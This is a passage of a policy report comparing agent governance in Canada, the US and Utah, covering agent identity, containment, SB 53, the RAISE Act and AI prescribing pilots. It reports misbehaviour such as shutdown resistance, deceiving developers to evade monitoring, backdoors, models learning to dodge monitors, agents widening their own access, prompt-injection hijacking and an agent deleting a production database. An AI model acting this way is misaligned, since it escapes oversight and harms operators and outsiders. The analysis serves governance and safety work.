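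Loss of control falls mostly under behaviour, where the agencies discuss deception, resistance to shutdown and abilities that designers didn't foresee. Their term "rogue agents" is misleading here because it appears under structural risks and refers mainly to agents that an attacker has compromised. The US agencies used a different classification in October, when NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for agents in training and testing. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a hijacked agent would not by itself count as a control incident.

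Cascading failures fall mainly in the structural group. The agencies describe two ways they spread. One agent can pass a false statement to the next, as in Singapore's example of the invented stock figure. An attacker who compromises one agent can also affect any agent that fully trusts it, even without a factual error. This account of cascades is fuller than TC260's.

### The agent as a principal

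In computer security, a principal is anything a system can identify and give permissions to, such as an employee's account. An agent that runs under its user's account, or shares a password with other agents, has no identity of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to make each agent a distinct principal, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

For the purchasing agent, this would work roughly as follows. The company enters the agent in a trusted register and ties its identity to a role, such as buying office supplies. Before each payment, the agent proves its identity again and gets a credential for that action. A central service checks the request against the agent's role, and the system refuses any agent or key not in the register. The agent can't widen its own permissions. If it hands part of its job to another agent, the system records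 who granted the permission and when it expires.

With this arrangement, the company can cut off one agent without locking out its user, and an investigator can tell the agent's actions from the user's. The company can also work out in advance the most the agent could do, because this depends on the agent's permissions and those of anything it can get to act on its behalf. This limit holds whatever the agent is trying to do, provided the checks work.

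Verifying an agent's identity shows who made a request but not why. If an attacker hijacks the purchasing agent with a hidden instruction, its requests still carry valid credentials. The agencies acknowledge that the logs would then look legitimate, which would delay detection. They recommend that systems require signed instructions and compare an agent's current goal with the one its operators approved. This comparison depends on how precisely the operators described the goal, and a general assistant's goal is difficult to describe precisely.

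The larger gap is harm from actions an agent is allowed to take. Suppose a recruitment agent has its own keys, reads only the CVs it should and sends its ranking only to the hiring manager, but ranks women lower than equally qualified men. It would pass every security check because it never exceeded its permissions. The agencies mention only in passing that corrupted data can cause bias, that groups of agents can amplify it, and that operators should watch for it. They don't explain how to measure bias or what a rejected applicant could do about it. Singapore lists unfair actions as a separate harm, and the EU puts recruitment agents in its high-risk class.

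The guidance is mostly about how an organisation protects itself from its own agents, and it generally contains little about people outside the organisation. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list, for example, had no relationship with the agent's user, and the gym had not deployed the agent. The guidance might still have led the assistant's developer to build in an approval step.

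The agencies suggest a safety method that could narrow this gap, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, then look for commands that could cause them in some circumstances, even if every component works as designed. Those losses could include an unfair refusal, but the agencies recommend the method mainly for finding security problems and leave the choice of losses to each organisation.

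### Canada's guide for public servants

Canada's government has gone further on fairness in its advice to its own staff. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how federal departments are run, published the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in May 2026. It addresses federal departments and public servants, and describes four levels of autonomy using an agent that schedules meetings:

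- Assistive: the software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations.
- Semi-autonomous: the agent proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval.
- High autonomy: the agent arranges the meeting from a general instruction, logs what it did and tells the user.
- Adaptive autonomy: the agent also watches for changes in people's availability, proposes or makes new arrangements within set limits, and refers exceptions to a person.

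The secretariat generally expects risk to rise with autonomy, but its autonomy levels are not risk tiers because it attaches no separate duties to each one. The levels also rank agents by how freely they act, regardless of the stakes. A semi-autonomous agent that drafts benefit refusals could do much more harm than an adaptive one that reschedules meetings. The guide accounts for the stakes by naming high-impact contexts, which include grants, procurement, regulation, and decisions that affect people's rights, finances or access to services. In many federal settings, it recommends limiting agents to narrow internal work and leaving final decisions to public servants. Departments must also check whether an agent falls under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a separate, mandatory policy.

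The guide adds two principles for agents to Canada's existing ones for generative AI. "Bounded autonomy" prevents unsafe actions by strictly limiting an agent's data, tools and permissions. It includes a label such as "draft only" and a short list of what the agent can and cannot do. "Recoverability" limits the damage when prevention fails by letting staff pause the agent, stop it and return the system to a safe state. The stop switch must be outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to alter its logs.

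Canada is more precise than Singapore about which actions may go ahead without human approval. The Canadian guide calls for a review or confirmation step whenever an agent sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates something, unless the impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. Any of these actions that is irreversible therefore always needs review. This could produce many approval requests, so departments must also plan and fund enough oversight and deal with reviewer fatigue.

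One of the guide's illustrative cases shows how an agent can cause trouble through an action it is allowed to take. A service agent drafts replies and sorts requests, but has no permission to close them. In some ticketing systems, however, certain replies or transfers automatically mark a request as resolved. During a busy period, the agent triggers such closures, which would have left some clients with incomplete service. Because the team had prepared for this, the system detects the closures quickly and staff reopen the requests. A list of forbidden actions would not have been enough, since the closures were a side effect, so the department also had to map how the ticketing system responds to each permitted action. The secretariat presents the case as a success for its approach, but the example is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such safeguards work.

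The guide also covers passive loss of control. The secretariat warns that busy employees may start treating an agent's rankings as decisions and lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. It recommends that human experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which tests both the experts and the agent. It also advises departments to check whether outcomes differ between groups, which could reveal that a recruitment agent is biased even when all its permissions are in order.

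Under the Canadian rule, a named human owner is always responsible for an agent. If the owner leaves the department, the department must pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes it over. China's TC260 recommends revoking a retired agent's credentials, but the Canadian rule covers agents that still work and no longer have an owner.

### Recommendations on containment

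The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal innovation department leads, has published a second set of Canadian recommendations, for organisations more widely. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reported on 4 December that the new guidance explains how to restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, wrote it for organisations to adapt to their own level of risk, according to the university's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*.

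As in Singapore, two organisations could therefore rate the same agent differently. Containment, like the joint guidance, overlooks harm that agents cause within their intended tasks, because it aims only to prevent harm beyond them. Ranking applicants is the recruitment agent's intended task, so restricting it to that task does not help the women it ranks too low.

### How voluntary advice gains legal weight

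None of these documents carries penalties. The agencies state that their joint guidance isn't legal advice and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Disregarding the Canadian guide breaks no law, although the Directive or other rules may still bind a department. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa comments on an international declaration that Canada had joined. He says that non-binding statements send a signal but do not replace regulation, because nobody follows them up.

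Voluntary advice can become legally binding if a buyer writes it into a contract. A department that buys a service agent could require a draft-only mode, an external stop switch and a log that the agent can't alter. If the supplier left out the switch, the department could refuse the product or claim damages for breach of contract. The joint guidance suits this use, since the agencies encourage operators to consult it when choosing agents, and recommend guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's components. Some of its recommendations would make better contract terms than others, because a buyer can test whether a system rejects an unregistered agent but would find it hard to prove that a supplier had failed to "build AI literacy".

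Audits are a slower way for the guidance to influence companies. The agencies recommend regular outside reviews of systems with powerful permissions, and the Canadian guide calls for regular audits and for logs that investigators can understand. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's agents all share one password. The finding has no legal force, but the company's managers now know about the fault and that six security agencies advise against it. If they don't fix it and an attacker exploits it, the audit report may be used as evidence against them. A regulator that enforces a general duty to protect personal data could also use the guidance to judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

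The same question of reasonable care arises when a victim sues for negligence. The joint guidance would help a claimant show that a danger was foreseeable. For example, the agencies describe almost exactly the case of a purchasing agent with access to everything, so a company that used one could hardly argue that nobody had thought of the risk. The company also couldn't easily claim that the advice was obscure. A law firm's note, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), came out within three weeks of the guidance. In July, Canada issued its own web edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review the guidance.

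A defendant could also use the guidance, by showing that it followed the advice and was attacked anyway. A court doesn't have to treat official advice as the legal standard of care. Unlike Singapore's GovTech, which marks its essential controls as Level 0, the agencies list dozens of recommendations without marking which ones are essential, so almost every company will have skipped some. The victim would also have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. That is easiest when one obvious control was absent, such as human approval before an agent deletes important records. It is much harder for a rejected job applicant, because the agencies recommend so little on bias that a company could follow nearly all of their advice and still treat the applicant unfairly.

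## United States: voluntary standards and state laws on frontier models

CISA and the National Security Agency helped write the Five Eyes guidance, but the United States has no federal law specifically for AI agents. Federal work on agents consists mainly of voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and much of it is unfinished. California and New York have passed binding laws, but these apply only to the few companies that train the most powerful models.

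Recent federal documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", a change President Trump ordered on 29 September 2026. As Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, the order keeps the existing federal definition of AI, so an "SI agent" need not be more capable than an AI agent.

### NIST's general framework and its questions about agents

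NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and has based its later work on it. The framework is final and voluntary, and it covers all kinds of AI. It divides an organisation's work into four functions: Govern (decide who is responsible), Map (find the risks in a particular use), Measure and Manage. It groups harms by who suffers them: people, organisations, or wider systems such as the economy and the environment. It has no risk tiers and no class for agents, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

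NIST turned to agents in January 2026 with a call for public comment. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that combine a generative model with software that gives it tools, if they can make lasting changes outside themselves. An agent that updates customer records is within its scope, but a chatbot that only looks them up is not. NIST asked about three groups of risk that come from the model inside the agent:

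- An attacker manipulates the model through the data it learns from or reads, for example by prompt injection.
- Somebody has deliberately built a backdoor into the model, so that it misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger.
- Nobody has interfered with the model, but it still threatens security because it games its instructions or pursues goals its operators didn't intend.

The third group covers misaligned behaviour that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, the usual concerns of computer security. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails would qualify because they were no longer available to her. A biased recruitment agent fits this group as poorly as it fits the joint guidance.

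NIST also asked people not to comment on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so the espionage campaign that used Claude Code was outside the request. NIST has separate draft guidance for model developers on misuse.

The request drew more than 80 substantive comments (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues set out the results for NIST in May (2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that established security practices still help but need adapting. This agreement is less striking than it sounds, because people who answer a call about security threats are likely to think the threats are serious. The analysis is complete, but it summarises opinions and does not set a standard.

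In February, while comments were still coming in, NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on security and identity. Like China's agent policy, it also has a commercial purpose, since NIST wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

A checklist for agents may come from another project. NIST plans to publish "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. Two of the five proposed overlays cover agents, one for single agents and one for groups. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October, still lists both as proposals. The only overlay with a detailed outline is for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies and does not have to take actions.

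That delay matters because federal agencies are already using agents. In its March public comment, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had asked NIST to put the agent overlays first and to issue interim advice.

### Agent identity

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is working on how an organisation can tell which agent took an action and for whom. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) divides the identity problem into five parts: distinguishing agents from people, granting agents permissions, linking each agent to the user it acts for, logging its actions, and tracing the data that influenced it. The paper does not classify harms.

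For example, when an agent files expense claims for an employee, the finance system should recognise it as an agent, check that the employee may file claims and has delegated that task, and record both identities. If a strange claim turns up later, an investigator can look for the email or receipt that prompted it.

Booth and colleagues ask the public how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Terminal 3's payroll agent avoids this problem because it follows the same steps every month. A general assistant's tasks are harder to predict, and a company that tries to cover every task it might get will probably give it too much access.

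The project starts with agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though a later stage may cover public-facing and personal agents. A gym could use the resulting advice to manage its own booking agent, but not to recognise a customer's assistant that logs in with the customer's password.

In NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo acknowledge that consumer agents pose a harder problem, because a business may be unable to tell such an agent from its user. Like IMDA, they warn that people tire of constant approval requests. Users could instead approve a plan in advance, but this works only if they understand the plan and the system makes the agent follow it.

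*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and still asks for more. The centre has not yet drafted a project description, and it intends to write a practical guide after that.

### Control incidents during training and testing

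The federal document that deals most closely with loss of control is a finished set of ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. According to the National Law Review, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. An unauthorised payment or message to an outsider could qualify. The agencies also define near misses as events that did not become incidents but foreseeably could have.

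This definition does not require a disaster or a lasting failure to stop the agent, so it covers many events that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count as loss of control. Security incidents are usually understood as attacks on a computer system, but in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. The victim may still be another company's system.

The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the restrictions placed on them. After an incident, developers should stop the affected runs, preserve the evidence, and check that stronger controls would have caught the behaviour, such as by replaying it. They should also retrain the model carefully, because penalising only the misbehaviour that monitors detect could teach it to avoid the monitors.

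Members of a NIST consortium group on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That probably made the advice more workable for developers, but it is less useful to everyone else. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga estimates that about half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent when it was hit, so none belonged to the document's main audience. A security company has something to gain from this criticism, but the criticism is largely fair. Although the practices tell developers to notify third parties whose systems an agent has compromised, they give those third parties little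 help with spotting the intrusion themselves.

NIST may fill part of this gap when it revises its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and that NIST is still considering whether to write a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would give companies federal advice to follow if, for example, an agent deleted a database without anyone having attacked it.

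### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

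A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
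- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last two apply most directly to agents. An unsupervised agent that steals $2 billion from bank accounts meets the definition, and so does a model that escapes its developer's control and causes damage on that scale. An agent that ignores its user's instructions and deletes one small company's database does not, because the damage is far too small.

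Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The framework must cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. These rules partly meet the demands of Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

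SB 53 separately defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; death or injury caused by theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour); death or injury caused by loss of control of a model; and deception by a model. They have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

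The clause on deception is the only one of the four that can apply before anyone suffers harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour, so developers do not have to report every test that succeeds in doing so. If a model disabled its monitoring and lied about it during an ordinary coding test, the exclusion would not apply, but the state would still have to show that the episode raised the risk of catastrophe.

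Suppose an agent in a test environment finds an open network connection, breaks into another company's server and copies files. It deceives no one, its logs record everything, nobody is hurt and the loss is small. The agent has left its developer's control in the everyday sense, but the developer could argue that this is not a critical safety incident. The federal practices would count it as a control incident, but reporting under them is voluntary unless another law requires it.

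### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Amendments in 2026 brought the act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The same |
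| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State body that oversees reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a less strict threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it defined reportable incidents more broadly. If a model acted without a user's request and its behaviour was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, the incident could be reportable even without injury or deception. It would have been much easier to apply that wording to the agent that broke into a server and left accurate logs. The June version also allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

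### Federal pressure on state laws

The federal government has tried to limit such laws. A budget bill in Congress included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace many of them. The order doesn't itself cancel any state law. That would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, so for now developers have to plan for both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

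SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's reporting requirements, if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict. The October practices probably would not meet that condition, because they leave much of the reporting up to the developer.

### Agents that fall between the two levels

Most everyday failures happen in organisations that use agents, not in the laboratories that train frontier models. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a case from May 2026 at PocketOS, a software company that serves automotive businesses. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

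NIST's advice on narrow access fits this case well, but PocketOS had no duty to follow it. The state laws do not apply to PocketOS because it used an agent and did not train a frontier model. The model's developer would not have had to report the deletion either, because nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The gap is wider for agents whose mistakes affect outsiders. NIST's security work does little to protect a job applicant whom a recruitment agent treats unfairly, and the frontier laws don't cover hiring, so the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law. An AI personal assistant that disrupts other people's bookings is outside the first stage of the identity project and far below the states' thresholds. So is an agent built on a smaller model, even if its owner has given it the passwords to a company's whole network.

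Other authorities have power over some of these agents. The Federal Trade Commission can use general consumer protection law, as in its probe of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Utah supervises a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. These powers depend on the harm or profession involved, so they don't amount to a classification of agents. David Soto, head of security at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting" and that the government should explain what existing rules mean for agents.

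### A proposed ladder of authority

In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, who advises organisations on adopting AI, proposes three levels for ranking federal agencies' AI agents by what they are allowed to do. His proposal is not federal policy.

Advisory AI reads approved information and suggests what to do, and a person remains responsible for acting. Agencies could use it widely with ordinary checks on privacy and accuracy. Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited setting, with short-lived credentials, full logs and rules for when they need approval. Consequential agents can change live systems, alter important records, contact outsiders without review, or make decisions with serious legal, financial or security effects. Before an agency grants this authority, Tsipursky wants an independent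 evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a rehearsed incident plan.

Each system would have an authority statement listing its credentials, its network access and the actions it can take without approval. An agency's managers would have to approve any increase in that authority. An agent like the one at PocketOS would be at the top level because it could delete live data, no matter how routine its task was or how much computing power went into its model. This makes the ladder a better guide to everyday damage than the state thresholds. It is also more useful than Canada's levels of autonomy, which don't account for the stakes.

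Tsipursky's classification is less reliable for decisions about people. A recruitment system that ranks applicants could end up at the lowest level because it looks advisory when a manager acts on the ranking, but the EU would treat the same system as high-risk. Tsipursky's top level includes decisions with legal or financial consequences, but he doesn't explain when a recommendation that people nearly always accept becomes a decision.

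An agent may also gain authority that nobody gave it. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strict limits may widen its access by exploiting a weakness or using abandoned credentials it finds. The agent could then do more than the agency intended when it wrote the authority statement, so agencies would need to test the limits as well as write them down.

FDD similarly describes most failures of agents as "authority failures", in which someone permitted an agent to do something it should never have been able to do. It gives no count to support "most", although PocketOS is a good example. It proposes identifying the worst outcomes first and designing the system so that the agent cannot cause them. FDD admits that this works best in clearly defined scenarios, and recommends monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

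### Voluntary standards or binding rules

Singapore's argument for flexible guidance applies here too, since NIST can revise a guide more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. SB 53's fixed threshold also excludes any model built with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even one as capable as the models the law covers. Companies have their own reasons to follow security advice. PocketOS lost its own data, and a supplier that can show its agents are safe should find it easier to sell them to the cautious customers Riggs and colleagues describe.

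These incentives are weaker when someone else bears the loss. An employer may never learn that its agent rejected the best applicant, and a developer whose agent damages a stranger's system may prefer not to disclose it. Voluntary reporting is least reliable for the incidents that would most embarrass a company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this by requiring developers to report the most serious incidents.

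The binding rules are still fairly light. They mostly require developers to publish their plans, follow them and report incidents, and let them decide which safeguards are good enough. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at or above the state's revenue threshold, while the EU can fine model providers up to 3% of turnover. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may therefore influence American developers more than the penalties do.

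Purchase contracts could make both NIST's standards and the joint guidance binding. FDD wants NIST to update its engineering standards for agents and federal buyers to require suppliers to follow them. It also wants buyers to require "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. These requirements would apply to small suppliers that SB 53 leaves out, if they want federal contracts. They would not cover agents that private companies build for themselves or buy from each other. NIST would also have to finish the standards before buyers could require them.

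## Regulatory sandboxes: what supervised trials of agents can show

Most of the schemes so far require somebody to estimate how likely an agent is to fail, but provide little evidence for the estimate. A regulatory sandbox could provide some, because a regulator watches the agent deal with real customers under agreed limits. Utah has gone further with this than most governments. An AI from the company Doctronic has handled repeat prescription requests there since January 2026, and an AI from the start-up Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments to new patients on 5 October.

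### From application to exit

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can temporarily relax a state rule for one company's AI product, but only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. For health products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has eight steps. After an informal conversation, the company sends a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets the office. It then writes a longer proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, on what the product does, how it could fail and how the company would monitor it. The office sends this to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, and holds a second meeting about their findings. Next, the company submits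 its privacy policy and insurance documents, and either demonstrates the product or provides a test environment, which the office also calls a sandbox, where officials can try to make the product fail. The last two steps are negotiating and signing the contract.

One schedule of the contract lists the legal relief, which may be an exemption from a rule, a cap on penalties, time to fix a breach before any penalty applies, or protection from state enforcement as long as the company keeps to the terms. Another contains the long proposal, without trade secrets, and so sets what the AI may do. This schedule is much like the authority statement that Gleb Tsipursky proposed for federal agents, except that a regulator has signed it.

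During the trial, the company reports data every month and meets with the office to discuss it. Every quarter, it should tell the public how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagreed with each other. By the end of the eleventh month, it submits an annual report, in which it can ask for an extension or a change in the law.

A trial lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, by 12 months each time. The office can end it at any time and for any reason, after which the original rule applies again. The office cannot rewrite rules by itself, so a company whose trial goes well still needs the legislature or the licensing agency to change the rule before the three years run out.

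### The acne pilot

Nolla's patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history. The software rates the severity of the acne, chooses a treatment taking that history into account and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). It can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

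The AI must block or pass on certain patients to a physician, including minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The office calls these rules "hard stops". In the terms of IMDA's risk factors, the agent has a very small scope of action, while its autonomy grows in stages:

| Patients | What the AI does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Proposes a prescription | Two physicians, before it goes to a pharmacy |
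| 101 to 500 | Sends the prescription itself | Physicians review every case afterwards, each week |
| After 500 | Sends the prescription itself | Physicians review at least 10% of cases each month |

To move on after the hundredth patient, Nolla must show that reviewing physicians agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and that the AI missed no hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The office must then approve the change. Companies must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and the AI immediately goes back to full physician review.

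Nolla passes the 95% test even if physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, but the true rate of disagreement could then plausibly be as high as 10%. The test also counts a disagreement over two similar creams the same as a dangerous mistake, although the separate rule on hard stops should catch some of the dangerous mistakes.

Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results from live patients yet. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests before the launch. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that more than 10,000 cases were tested in advance. Even that many stored cases can't show how live patients will behave, such as whether they will answer the question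 about pregnancy correctly when they want a prescription.

### Results from the refill pilot

Doctronic's pilot is older and has produced some figures. Its AI may renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, but not start a new one or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. After a second physician reviewed those, at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases.

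The 97% figure is a lenient measure because it requires only one favourable opinion out of two. The 91% figure better indicates what would happen in a clinic with one doctor. Doctors often disagree among themselves, so the 91% should also be compared with their usual rate of agreement. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

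The AI was also cautious, and physicians considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary. The state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to change it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found potential weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

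About seven months into the pilot, a physician was still approving every renewal. The published figures therefore describe an AI that advises a doctor and give no direct evidence of how it performs alone.

Some of the most useful lessons have been about the conditions under which the AI operates. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic's AI should have to see a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. If the record is missing, the AI and both reviewing physicians could agree on a renewal and all be wrong. The state now lists stronger requirements on health records among its changes to the pilot, and it has also removed two drugs from the approved list.

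Doctors' organisations pushed for changes too. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state refused but set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Nolla met the board before getting permission, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

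### Who is liable during a trial

Patients can still sue if the AI injures them. Utah has agreed only that its licensing division will not enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against the company and some of its clinicians. According to Holland & Knight, this relief applies only to the described service and doesn't change the professional standard of care or shield anyone from liability.

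If Nolla's AI overlooked a patient's answer that she is pregnant and prescribed a cream she should not use, she could bring a malpractice claim against Nolla. The prescription also carries the name and identification number of an overseeing physician, who would be an obvious second defendant even without having looked at her case. The state requires companies to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability in their terms of use.

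The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also protects the state. It requires Doctronic to hold the office and the licensing division harmless for losses that arise from the trial, so the company bears the financial risk of an experiment it designed with the state.

The two pilots use different wording on victims' legal remedies. Doctronic's draft preserves the remedies of any individual harmed by the AI. The matching clause in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), mentions only people who are "physically harmed" and makes an exception for matters related to the relief. A patient whose facial photographs leaked would have to rely on another clause, which keeps Nolla subject to every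 law the agreement does not expressly waive. She would probably succeed, but the narrower wording gives a defendant a basis for contesting her claim.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about what the company would owe if its errors injured patients. The state has since had the terms changed to clarify liability. Courts have yet to decide how a standard of care written for doctors applies to software that no doctor supervised in a given case.

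### What 500 prescriptions without a serious error would prove

Suppose Nolla treats its first 100 patients without a serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If each prescription has the same probability *p* of a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance of *n* prescriptions in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run has a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

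| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But if it were 0.6% and the service grew to 100,000 patients, about 600 of them would receive a seriously wrong prescription. One serious error among the first 500 patients would raise the bound to just under 1%.

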